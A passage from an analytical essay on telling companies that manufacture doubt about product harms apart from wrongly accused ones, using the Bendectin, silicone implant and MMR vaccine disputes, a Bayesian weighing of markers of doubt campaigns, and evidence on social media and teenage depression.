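A lack of reported harm is evidence of safety only to the extent that somebody looked in a way that would have found the harm. If a hospital database would contain few cases of later addiction whether or not the drug was dangerous, we learn almost nothing about the danger from finding few. The same reasoning applies to benefit, and the companies assumed that opioids worked for years as readily as they assumed that they were safe for years. In 1996 nobody knew how many patients would become addicted after a year on the tablets, but Purdue's representatives told doctors it was fewer than one in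 a hundred.

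## Products that were wrongly accused, 1977 to 2013

A company with a safe product may also pay for research, hire friendly experts and fight its critics in court, because it wants the research done and has no reason to give in to a mistaken lawsuit. The records of lead, cigarettes and opioids cannot show how common this is, because those products were harmful. To find out, one has to look at companies whose products were cleared by later evidence, at least of the main charge, such as the makers of a morning sickness pill, silicone breast implants and a childhood vaccine.

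### Bendectin

About 17.5 million American women took Bendectin for morning sickness between 1957 and 1982, according to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), an appeals court ruling printed in Environmental Law Reporter. People had good reason to be suspicious of it, because thalidomide, another morning sickness drug, had caused thousands of babies to be born with missing or stunted limbs. Richardson-Merrell, which made Bendectin and later became Merrell Dow, had applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States.

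Between 2% and 3% of babies have a birth defect whatever their mothers take. Among the 17.5 million pregnancies in which women took Bendectin, that means 350,000 to 525,000 affected children even if the pill was harmless. Limb defects occur in fewer than one birth in a thousand, but that still allows for up to 17,500 cases. The mothers of all these children could truthfully say that they took Bendectin and had a child with a birth defect.

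The suits began in 1977. According to Slaughter's *FDA approval of doxylamine pyridoxine therapy for use*, the first major trial opened in January 1980, and more than 300 suits were pending by 1983, when Merrell withdrew the drug. The company said its reasons were financial and unrelated to safety.

*In Re Richardson-Merrell, Inc* (Rubin, 1985) describes how Rubin, a federal judge in Ohio, handled the largest group of Bendectin cases. Merrell offered $120 million to settle all present and future claims, but an appeals court ruled that he could not bind all the claimants to one settlement. He then held a single trial on causation alone for 818 claims. The jury heard 19 experts over 21 days, deliberated for less than a day and found for Merrell. Other juries disagreed, including one in Washington that awarded $95 million in 1987, by which time Merrell had won 13 of 17 trials, according to the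 Pink Sheet's *Bendectin $95 Mil. Judgment Against Merrell Dow in D.C. Federal Court*. An appeals court overturned that award in 1990.

The epidemiological evidence was much more consistent than the jury verdicts. More than 30 published studies had covered over 130,000 patients, and none had found that Bendectin caused birth defects. *Bendectin and birth defects* (McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues, 1994) pooled 27 studies and found that babies exposed to the drug had 0.95 times the risk of other babies, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.04. Lamm was also Merrell's expert witness, but anyone could repeat the calculation from the published studies.

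Some studies did report links with particular defects. In 1989 Mark Klebanoff of the National Institutes of Health and his colleagues examined 31,564 births in California. They found no excess of major defects overall, but three of the 58 types were significantly more common after Bendectin. At the usual significance threshold of one in twenty, chance would produce about three such results in 58 tests. *What is Bendectin and why was it controversial?*, a page from a campaign group founded by the mother in that first trial, still cites links with limb defects, cleft palates and hernias of the diaphragm.

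### What Merrell did wrong

Merrell was innocent of the main charge, but it was not honest. The worst evidence of its dishonesty came out in the case of Jeffrey Blum, a Pennsylvania boy with clubfeet, whose family won $19.2 million from a jury in 1994. An appeals court reversed the verdict in *Blum v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Beck, 1997). The family's main expert, Alan Done, had taken the raw data from a published study and removed its adjustments for hospital, ethnic group and mother's age, so those factors could again distort the results. The state's highest court agreed with the appeals court in 2000.

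Ronald Castille, one of the dissenting judges in *Blum v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Flaherty, 2000), described the company's conduct. A former Merrell vice-president had agreed under questioning that for thirty years the company had chosen which information about Bendectin to give the FDA. When an experiment found heart defects in monkeys, Merrell paid over $300,000 from its litigation budget for a second one, which gave a more favourable result. The company's leading expert sent drafts of his scientific articles to its lawyers for approval. A Boston University epidemiologist received $1.8 million in research support after his study cleared the drug. He had included women who took it after their babies' limbs had formed, and admitted that this would hide part of any effect.

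The trial judge concluded that "purchased research" had helped to create the scientific consensus. This was a good reason to discount the studies Merrell had paid for, but the company did not control all the evidence. The FDA had reviewed the drug in 1980 and found no basis for the charge. Birth defects also apparently did not become rarer after Bendectin left the market, though they should have if the drug had been a common cause.

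Merrell also fought hard in court. FindLaw's *Products Liability Update*, written from the defence side, recommends the company's vigorous attack on the claimants' theories and experts. One of those experts was William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who had helped to expose thalidomide. In 1993 a tribunal struck him off the medical register for publishing falsified results from experiments on whether a drug similar to one of Bendectin's original ingredients caused birth defects in rabbits.

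### The *Daubert* ruling

The dispute also produced the rule that American federal courts now apply to expert evidence. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, two boys with limb defects, sued Merrell in California. They did not contest the company's summary of the published studies, but offered eight well-qualified experts who relied on test-tube and animal experiments, the drug's chemical resemblance to suspect substances, and recalculations of other people's studies. The lower courts excluded this testimony under the 1923 *Frye* rule, which allowed only techniques that scientists in the field generally accepted.

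In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, Blackmun (1993) wrote for the Supreme Court that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the *Frye* test. Trial judges must now ensure that expert testimony is relevant and reliable. Blackmun suggested asking whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often the technique errs, what standards govern its use, and how widely scientists accept it. No single factor is decisive, and judges should examine the expert's methods, not the conclusions. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, doubted that judges had the authority to become "amateur scientists".

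The decision was a setback for Merrell, which had wanted to keep the stricter *Frye* rule, but the company still won the case in 1995. Judge Alex Kozinski's appeals panel noted that none of the experts had studied whether Bendectin causes limb defects before lawyers hired them, and that none had published such work in a scientific journal. None of them would testify that the drug more than doubled the risk. California law required proof that Bendectin had more likely than not caused these boys' injuries. Kozinski reasoned that because the background rate was one limb defect per thousand births, the rate among users had to exceed two per thousand.

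The requirement follows from the arithmetic of specific causation, but it can be harsh. Suppose a drug raised the rate from 1 to 1.5 per thousand. It would injure about 8,750 children among 17.5 million users, and all of them would lose in court if they had only statistical evidence. Kozinski acknowledged this but answered that a looser rule would compensate many people whom the drug had not harmed. So a company can win under *Daubert* even if its product is unsafe. Two later Supreme Court rulings told appeals courts to defer to the trial judge's decision and extended the judge's duty to engineers and other experts, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Supreme Court's Trilogy on Admissibility of Expert Testimony* explains.

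In its *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999), the FDA confirmed that neither safety nor effectiveness was the reason for the withdrawal. A Canadian company had kept selling the same combination of an antihistamine and vitamin B6, and in April 2013 the FDA approved it for the American market as Diclegis. The Associated Press' *FDA Approves Return of Drug for Morning Sickness* (2013) called the old scare "a false alarm". How well the drug works is less certain. An analysis of one of the early trials found missing data and many dropouts, according to Scientific American's *New Study Raises Concerns About Morning Sickness Drug*.

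### Silicone breast implants

Surgeons began using silicone implants in the 1960s, before the FDA had power over medical devices. In the 1980s women started suing the makers, chiefly Dow Corning, saying that leaking silicone had given them autoimmune diseases, in which the body attacks its own tissue. The FDA had not found that the implants caused disease, but it restricted them in 1992 because the makers had not proved them safe. In 1994 the makers agreed to pay more than $4 billion.

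The first large study appeared that June. Sherine Gabriel and her colleagues at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 women of similar age from the same county. Five women with implants and ten without developed one of the diseases in question, so the rates were almost equal. But with so few cases, the confidence interval ran from about a third of the normal risk to three times it. Claimants' lawyers then demanded hundreds of manuscripts and a mass of medical records from Gabriel, who said this seriously hampered her research.

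Congress asked the Institute of Medicine, the medical arm of the National Academies, for a review. The resulting report, *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999), found no evidence that the implants caused disease affecting the whole body. Its patient summary, *Information for Women About the Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (2000), says that some women with implants "are indeed very ill", but that there is no evidence the implants made them ill. British and court-appointed American panels had already reached similar conclusions.

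Zuckerman (1999), in *When The Subject is Breast Implants, How Much Information is Enough?*, objected that the finding on autoimmune disease rested on only 17 epidemiological studies, almost all of them partly funded by implant makers or plastic surgeons. The agreement of three panels is a weak answer, because they largely read the same studies. A better answer is that the lawsuits alleged widespread illness, and a large effect would have been hard to miss in so many comparisons. Small increases in rare diseases are harder to rule out. A 2018 analysis of the makers' follow-up data reported some, although the FDA disputed its conclusions. The review had also found no link with cancer, but in 2011 the FDA reported a possible link with a rare cancer of the immune system, which later turned out to occur mainly with textured implants.

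The makers had also done wrong. The implants often rupture, or harden as scar tissue tightens around them, and many women need repeat surgery. Dow Corning's own staff had complained in internal memos that the company lacked long-term safety data, while it assured surgeons that the product was safe. After Maria Stern won a verdict in 1984, a court order kept the documents from her case secret for years. Dow Corning's internal papers show that it knew about the leaks and the missing research, but not that it believed its implants caused autoimmune disease.

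### The MMR vaccine and manufactured alarm

Manufactured alarm is the counterpart of strategic doubt. Someone spreads alarm about a harm because doing so serves an interest, disregarding what they know or could easily find out. The best-documented example concerns the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at a London hospital, and 12 colleagues described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders in *The Lancet*. The parents of eight linked the onset of symptoms to the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The paper said it had not proved an association, but at a press conference Wakefield called for separate vaccines instead of the combined one. Vaccination rates in England fell from about 92% to 80% over the following years, and measles returned.

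Readers did not know that a lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's makers had hired Wakefield two years before the paper. Deer reports in *Secrets of the MMR scare* that Wakefield charged £150 an hour, eventually earning £435,643 plus expenses, and had identified the "syndrome" before doing the study meant to find it. The money came from legal aid, the public fund for people who cannot afford a lawyer. The Sunday Times (2006) found that the fund had paid £3.4 million to doctors and scientists recruited by the claimants' lawyers. The fund had no stake in the alarm, but this was little protection because lawyers with a case to win chose the experts.

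Wakefield's defenders have one good point. The Independent's *MMR scientist did not hide link with legal case, letter reveals* cites a May 1998 letter in *The Lancet* in which he wrote that he had agreed to help evaluate some of the children for the Legal Aid Board. But the letter appeared three months after his paper and did not mention payment.

The strongest evidence against Wakefield's claimed link between the MMR vaccine and autism is independent of his motives. A 2002 Danish study of 537,303 children found that vaccinated children had 0.92 times the risk of autism of unvaccinated children, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.24. spiked's *The anti-MMR gravy train derailed* (2007) notes that virologists also failed to find the link. The Legal Services Commission withdrew legal aid for the litigation in 2003, as it must when a case no longer has reasonable prospects. Ten of the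 authors on Wakefield's paper withdrew its interpretation in 2004. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in February 2010, after the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had found that Wakefield acted dishonestly. He has denied fraud, and his libel suits against his critics failed.

The vaccine had caused one real harm, a mild form of meningitis that sometimes resulted from the mumps strain in two brands. Researchers found the problem by looking for it, and in 1992 the British government stopped using those brands.

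Manufactured alarm can also appear in a published study. Tortini's *Mass Torts Made Less Bad* (2019) describes a paper on birth defects and Zofran, another anti-nausea drug, whose lead author had confidential ties to the claimants' lawyers. When the drug's maker asked for the documents, the lawyers refused and invoked privilege, as the cigarette companies had. The payments are relevant to judging the experts' work, but not the parents' honesty. Most people who sue a company are sincere, including most of the parents in these cases, and the same is probably true of those who now accuse AI companies.

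### Which markers the accused companies showed

| Marker | Merrell (Bendectin) | Implant makers | MMR vaccine makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge, public denial | Not of the alleged harm, but it withheld unfavourable animal results | Not of autoimmune disease, but of leaks and missing safety data | No sign |
| Steered funding | Yes | Yes | Little sign |
| Hidden sponsorship | Yes, including articles that lawyers edited | Not clearly | Little sign |
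| Impossible proof | No, since studies of users could settle the question | No, for the same reason | No |
| Shifted blame | No, it pointed to the normal rate of defects, correctly | Little sign | No |
| Attacks on researchers | Mainly on paid witnesses in court | Little sign; claimants' lawyers put pressure on Gabriel | Little sign; Wakefield sued his critics |
| Control of the data | Yes, in its reports to the FDA | Yes, through sealed documents | Little sign |
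| Attrition and secrecy in court | Fought hard, but offered to settle | Secrecy, though they also settled | Defended the suits |

Some makers of wrongly accused products also steered funding or litigated hard, so these tactics are weak evidence of strategic doubt, though three cases are too few to say how weak. None of the makers' known files contains an admission of the harm that the claimants alleged. This absence is informative for Bendectin and the implants, because claimants' lawyers spent years searching those files. It is less informative for the vaccine, because the British suit collapsed before trial.

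In all three disputes, researchers could also test the accusation without the company's permission. Klebanoff's team used births at a Californian health insurer, Gabriel's used the medical records of a Minnesota county, and the Danish team used national registers. The companies could keep their own papers secret, but researchers could still find out who had used the product and who had fallen ill.

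## Eight markers of strategic doubt and how much each one proves

Scholars have compiled lists of tactics from past doubt campaigns, hoping that people will recognise the next campaign sooner. But a list based only on guilty companies cannot show which tactics innocent companies also use.

Goldberg and Vandenberg compiled their 28 tactics in this way. All five campaigns they studied used the same five tactics: attacking the design of unwelcome studies, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated or absolute language, and influencing agencies or laws. Goldberg and Vandenberg regard these five as the strongest indication that doubt is manufactured.

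Goldberg and Vandenberg's evidence doesn't support that conclusion. They chose campaigns that were already well documented and had damaged health or the environment, and they looked at no wrongly accused company. Merrell also attacked the design of its critics' studies, with good reason, and hired reputable experts. Health charities lobby governments too. By contrast, disputing a causal link despite strong evidence, which is close to the definition of strategic doubt, appeared only in the tobacco campaign. Goldberg and Vandenberg also point out that many of the tactics cost money and all five organisations had plenty, so a long list of tactics may partly reflect how rich an organisation is.

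They don't offer the list as a scorecard, and they warn that hiding information, for example, should count for more than hosting a conference.

Shorter lists have similar problems. De Camargo reviews a list of 11 items that Godulla and colleagues expanded from an earlier list of five. One item is setting impossible expectations, such as demanding 100% certainty. Another is questioning scientists' personal motives, which would count against anyone who pointed out that a cigarette company had paid for a study.

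### The eight markers compared

The table sets out the eight markers from the records of lead, cigarettes and opioids, along with the honest conduct that each one resembles.

| Marker | What it looks like | Harmful products | Wrongly accused products | Honest conduct it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge, public denial | Internal papers accept a harm that the company disputes in public | Cigarettes clearly; lead paint, according to a Californian court; opioids less certainly | None, for the main charge | An employee raises a worry that colleagues examine and reject |
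| Steered funding | Money goes to questions, methods or people likely to help the funder | All three | Bendectin, implants | A company pays for research that nobody else will fund |
| Hidden sponsorship | Readers do not learn of the company's role | All three | Bendectin | Authors follow the lax disclosure customs of their field |
| Impossible proof | The company never says what would satisfy it, or asks for more each time | Lead, cigarettes | None | A critic asks for a better study that someone could run |
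| Shifted blame | The company blames users, parents or other causes so that nobody examines the product | All three | None; Merrell correctly cited the normal rate of birth defects | The other cause is real |
| Attacks on researchers | The company threatens critics' standing or livelihood instead of answering them | Lead and, by some accounts, cigarettes | Mainly paid witnesses in court | Someone reports genuine misconduct |
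| Control of the data | The company limits access to information that would settle the question | Lead, cigarettes; opioids, according to prosecutors | Bendectin, implants | A company protects privacy or trade secrets |
| Attrition and secrecy in court | The company exhausts opponents or keeps documents sealed | Cigarettes clearly; Purdue's bankruptcy is ambiguous | Implants (secrecy); Merrell fought hard | A defendant resists a mistaken lawsuit |

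Three cases on each side are too few to establish how common a marker is. For example, none of the three wrongly accused industries demanded impossible proof. But even if 63% of all such industries did, a random sample of three would include none of them about one time in twenty.

Later evidence cleared the products of every company in the comparison group, yet some of those companies, like Merrell, behaved dishonestly. The markers are therefore better evidence about a company's conduct than about the safety of its product. Only studies of the product can establish whether it is harmful.

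### How a marker changes the odds

The likelihood ratio measures how much a marker proves. It is the marker's frequency among companies that spread strategic doubt divided by its frequency among honest ones. Seeing the marker multiplies the odds that the doubt is strategic by this ratio.

The figures in the next table are invented for illustration. Suppose we put the chance that a company's doubt is strategic at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, before looking at its conduct.

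| | Seen among strategic doubters | Seen among honest companies | Multiplies the odds by | The 25% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common marker | 9 in 10 | 7 in 10 | 1.3 | 30% |
| Distinctive marker | 8 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 16 | 84% |

The common marker appears in more of the guilty companies than the other marker does, but it barely changes the odds that a company is guilty, because most innocent companies show it too. Someone who studied only guilty companies would wrongly rank it as the stronger evidence.

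Several weak markers can add up. Five markers like the common one would multiply the odds by about 3.5 if they were independent, meaning that one marker did not make the others more likely among honest companies or among strategic ones. In practice, markers often share a source. A large legal budget pays for both friendly experts and long lawsuits, and a company can hide its sponsorship of research only if it sponsors some. Goldberg and Vandenberg are right that a variety of tactics is stronger evidence than one, but five tactics that all follow from having money are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

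Failing to find a marker is evidence against strategic doubt only if we could have seen the marker. If a company's files are open and the distinctive marker is missing, the odds of strategic doubt fall to about a fifth of what they were. If outsiders get to see the files in only one dispute in ten, finding the marker would still multiply the odds by 16, but not finding it would reduce them by less than a tenth. So when a company's files are closed, the lack of an incriminating memo is almost no evidence that its doubt is honest.

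### What each marker is worth

Private knowledge with public denial is the strongest marker, because strategic doubt is defined by what the speaker knew. A chemist's survey of the medical literature, like the one Teague wrote for R.J. Reynolds in 1953, shows that the information had reached the company. It is much stronger evidence if the executives who made the public denials had read it. Large companies employ people who worry about many things that turn out to be harmless, so one alarmed email proves little unless colleagues accepted what it said.

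Demanding impossible proof is probably the most useful marker while a dispute is still going on, because it appears in public statements. Anyone can ask a company which result would change its position, then compare the answer with what the company says once such a result exists. But early in a dispute, asking for better evidence is usually reasonable, so this marker takes time to become clear.

Blaming another cause is stronger evidence of strategic doubt if that cause could not account for the harm. The normal rate of birth defects could explain the cases in the Bendectin suits, but Fisher's proposed gene for both smoking and lung cancer could not explain the high rate of lung cancer in smokers. A company that blames another cause without checking whether its effect is large enough to explain the harm is behaving more like the cigarette makers than like Merrell, which made Bendectin.

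Attacks on researchers also come from people who are right about the main question. Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher who had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, publicly criticised anti-smoking groups for exaggerating how quickly second-hand smoke harms the heart. He reports in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that fellow campaigners called him a traitor, accused him of taking tobacco money and expelled him from an email list. The attackers were still right that smoking is deadly. An attack is better evidence of strategic doubt when it replaces an answer to the findings, and when the attacker pays for it or profits from it.

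Control of the data means little if researchers can get the information elsewhere, as they could for Bendectin, implants and the measles vaccine. It is serious if no other source exists, because the company can then decide whether anyone settles the question. Hidden sponsorship is stronger evidence than open sponsorship, since a company has less reason to hide its role if it expects readers to trust the work anyway, but Merrell, which made Bendectin, also hid its sponsorship. Steered funding and hard-fought lawsuits are the weakest markers on their own.

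### How true results can mislead

Besides choosing which questions to fund, as the cigarette makers did, a company can mislead with true results by choosing which ones people see.

Suppose a complaint clears up in 50% of people who keep using a product and 60% of those who stop. The first figure is well known, and researchers are trying to estimate the second by asking volunteers to stop. Small studies will often miss the difference by chance.

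| Volunteers in each study | Studies in which giving up shows no advantage | Studies in which it looks worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 17% |
| 50 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 1.7% |

If researchers run a hundred studies of ten people each, about 37 will show no advantage in giving up the product. A company can publicise those 37 and ignore the rest. In those 37 studies combined, only about 44% of the people who gave up the product would have recovered, so carrying on would look safer even though every number was correct. If the same thousand volunteers took part in ten studies of a hundred people each, there would be a 76% chance that every study showed an advantage in giving up, leaving the company with nothing to publicise.

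Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of this strategy. Simulated scientists choose between an old practice that succeeds half the time and a new one that, unknown to them, is slightly better. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief in the new practice and tests whichever practice seems better. After each round, the scientists see their own results and those of their contacts, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the same odds calculation that applies to the markers.

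The model also includes policy makers, who run no experiments, start out sceptical of the new practice, and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policy makers only those in which the new practice succeeded less than half the time. In many runs the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite, though no scientist had cheated and the propagandist had invented nothing.

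The propagandist did best when the real difference was small, the studies were small, and each policy maker listened to few scientists. Adding scientists often helped the propagandist if the policy makers listened to no more of them than before, because a larger community produces more misleading results to collect.

In a second version of the model, the propagandist runs experiments using the same methods as everyone else but publishes only the favourable ones. The propagandist does best by making each experiment as small as possible. If the new practice succeeds 55% of the time, a thousand trials of one person each will yield about 450 failures that can be published, whereas a single trial of a thousand people has less than one chance in a thousand of favouring the old practice. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that passing on other people's results is often the better strategy for a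 company, because it is cheaper and attracts less suspicion.

They also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had reported results at random, so people with no stake in a dispute can prolong it.

The simulated policy makers are more gullible than real ones, since they never wonder why all the results they get from one source point the same way. They also sometimes count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist still misled the policy makers, but less effectively. The model shows that selective sharing can work, and Weatherall and colleagues rely on the history of tobacco for evidence that it did. The model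 also suggests that it would help to tell readers how many studies were run, because a reader who knows there were a hundred will ask what happened in the other 63.

### Choosing the scientists instead of the results

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a company can bias a field without hiding any results or influencing any scientist, using a group of heart drugs as its example. In 1979 Bernard Lown of Harvard suggested, with many caveats, that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks. His group judged drugs by whether patients lived longer, which took years and cost a great deal. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks.

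Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, who already held their views before the money arrived. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a great deal and sat on government advisory panels. The quick method became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had already killed tens of thousands of people or more. Many industry-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which suggests they were sincere.

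Holman and Bruner then simulated a community of 20 scientists who all wanted the truth but used different methods, some of which made a harmful drug look good. A company funded the scientists whose methods favoured the drug, which let them run more experiments. Occasionally a scientist left, and the replacement copied another scientist's method, most often that of a productive one. Even modest funding made the community less likely to reach the truth. Funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company had nobody to favour.

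In the model, a public agency that funded the most productive scientists made matters worse, because company money had made many of them productive. The community did better when the agency ignored work done for the company in judging applicants. The model assumes the company knows exactly how each scientist's method leans. No real funder knows this, so the model probably exaggerates how easily this strategy works, though the heart drugs show that rough knowledge can be enough.

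A researcher can therefore say truthfully that company money did not change his views without answering the charge of steered funding.

### Can anyone define harmful dissent?

Philosophers have tried to separate harmful from useful dissent without relying on anyone's motives. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) begins with an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, of $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted a report by the United Nations climate panel. It is hard to say what was wrong with this offer, because scientists often set out to get a particular result, and ambition or greed can lead them to good work. Many climate sceptics also believe what they say, and outsiders can rarely establish a scientist's motives.

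Biddle and Leuschner therefore proposed that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to science if it meets four conditions together:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks established standards of method.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

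Their example of the second and third conditions is research on bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that resembles the hormone oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, and none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that was unusually insensitive to oestrogen, although toxicologists had agreed to choose animals that respond to the kind of substance under test. Breaking that rule made the studies biased. Otherwise, they might only have reflected a preference about which error was worse.

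Biddle and Leuschner argue that such dissent harms science by forcing researchers to answer the same bad objections repeatedly and by making them afraid to state their conclusions. Needleman, for example, spent three years defending himself against the misconduct complaint.

Outsiders can check the four conditions without reading a company's files. But the conditions would have given no warning about the heart drugs, because counting irregular heartbeats had itself become the standard method. Biddle and Leuschner accept such gaps, since they claim only that dissent meeting all four conditions is harmful, not that all harmful dissent meets them. False alarms are more awkward for their account. The Bendectin study that included women who took the pill too late to affect their babies' limbs arguably meets all four conditions, yet its conclusion was correct.

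Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think the search for criteria is misguided. In *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014) rejected two common tests: whether dissenters respond to criticism and whether they share some standards with other scientists. In their 2018 book, *The Fight Against Doubt*, they argue that every proposed test would also exclude valuable dissent. Furman, in a review of the same title, gives their example of financial interest. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccines, had investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the climate panel, had investments in alternative energy. A rule against dissenters with money at stake would also have silenced them.

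De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that bad dissent does most of its damage where people already distrust scientists. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa listened to the few researchers who denied that HIV causes AIDS because he suspected mainstream scientists of racism. About 330,000 people died because treatment was delayed. On this view, earning trust matters more than identifying bad dissenters, and campaigns against dissent can backfire.

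Leuschner, in *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?*, replied that the worry about silencing good dissent is reasonable but that someone still has to expose manufactured dissent. The two sides are closer than they appear, because much depends on how people use a criterion. A journal that refused to publish anyone with a financial interest would do serious damage whenever it was wrong. If a marker only prompts readers to ask who paid, how many studies there were and where the data are, a mistake takes up some of an honest researcher's time, so weak evidence can justify those questions but not a ban.

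### Signs of honest doubt

Conduct that points towards honest doubt can be weighed in the same way. It is weak evidence if a company spreading strategic doubt would be just as likely to behave that way, so promises prove less than commitments that could harm the company's interests.

An honest doubter can say what would change his mind. Korteweg did so for smoking, but Kehoe never did for lead. A useful answer specifies a kind of study and a size of effect before the results are in, so that others can hold the company to it.

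Paying for a test that could show harm is more convincing. The test must have a good chance of finding any harm that exists, which rules out studies of ten people and studies that end before the harm would appear. It also matters who chooses the researchers, given what happened to Winkle's contracts.

Opening the data allows critics to repeat the analysis. The company should also list every study at its start, including those it later abandons, so that readers can tell if 37 reassuring results came from a hundred attempts. Even this can fail if the company has already looked at the data in private and announces only the studies it expects to go well. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe this danger in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Privacy can justify withholding some records, but it rarely justifies keeping a study's existence secret.

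Finally, an honest company applies the same standard to benefits and harms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had counted an improvement in users' well-being as real if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with academics, used a stricter standard. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform, a result that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. After adjusting for the number of outcomes they had tested, the researchers put that probability at 7.6% and reported no significant effect. The adjustment was good practice, but the result would still have passed the 10% test that Meta's researchers had used for well-being.

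## Social media companies and teenagers, 2017 to 2026

Meta's studies of its own users are part of a longer dispute about whether social media harms teenagers, which is the nearest precedent for the dispute over chatbots. Both concern the same age group, similar harms and some of the same companies, including Meta and Google. The evidence against social media is much weaker than the evidence against cigarettes was by 1959, and researchers with no stake in the answer still disagree. But Meta has acted in ways that match several of the markers of strategic doubt.

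### Haidt's case and the objections to it

In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge asked in *The Atlantic* whether smartphones had destroyed a generation. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made a fuller case in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. He notes that depression rose among teenagers as they acquired smartphones and began to carry social media with them all day. In US government surveys, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds reporting a major episode of depression in the past year rose from 8% in 2010 to nearly 16% in 2019, and the rise was largest among girls. Haidt argues that constant access to social media reduced teenagers' sleep, concentration and time with friends in person. He also points out that the girls who use social media most are more often depressed than those who use it little. Auerbach (2026), in *Meta's Jonathan Haidt "smear campaign" is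 Big Tech overreach*, credits the book with helping to persuade governments to ban social media for children under 16.

Critics reply that the association is small. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Twenge and Haidt answered that this figure combined television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link between social media and poor mental health in girls was several times stronger.

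Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature* and objected that the association may run the other way, because teenagers who are already unwell use social media more or use it differently. Odgers (2026), in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, stands by that review and cites a National Academies committee that found "small effects and weak associations". She does not deny that children come to harm online, but she says that violence, stress at school and economic hardship are the strongest predictors of mental health problems. She also says that the number of children who lost a parent to drug overdoses or firearms more than doubled between 2011 and 2021.

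Odgers may be right about which teenagers become depressed, but that would not explain why more of them did. A cause can raise the rate of depression only by becoming more common or more harmful. Child poverty in the United States fell during the 2010s. Overdose deaths rose, but only about 320,000 children lost a parent to one over the decade. That is fewer than one child in 200, far too few to explain an increase of eight percentage points.

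This does not establish Haidt's explanation either. Cornfield's argument against a hidden factor worked only because smokers had a much higher risk of lung cancer than nonsmokers. Many ordinary differences between families could produce an association as weak as the one between social media and depression.

### What trials of giving up an app can show

Researchers can avoid reverse causation by choosing at random who leaves an app. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports two large experiments before the 2020 US election, which compared people who left for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. The longer break improved a combined index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces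 well-being* reports a French trial during the 2022 presidential election that also found a small improvement. Pooling it with earlier trials gave an average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations.

The improvement of 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. If teenagers' mood follows a bell curve, the whole curve would have to shift by about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly seven times as much, to raise the share with depression from 8% to 16%. So either the trials greatly understate the harm to teenagers or most of the rise has other causes.

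There are good reasons to think the trials understate the harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that harms which build up over years should not disappear in a few weeks. A six-week trial of giving up cigarettes would have found almost no fall in lung cancer. A person who quits social media alone also lives among people who still use it, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. The election experiments also recruited adults, and the effect on a 13-year-old could be quite different.

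Other features of the trials could exaggerate the harm. Participants know they have given up the app and may report feeling better because they expect to. People who agree to leave an app for a study may also be the ones least happy with it.

The trials therefore support a small average harm to adults over a few weeks, but provide little evidence about years of use in adolescence. Haidt's supporters can fairly point out this limitation, but if they used it to dismiss every disappointing trial, their claim would be as hard to refute as Kehoe's. Researchers could test the claim by assigning whole schools to give up social media, so that groups of friends leave together, or by comparing places that introduce age limits at different times.

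### How companies can steer research without fraud

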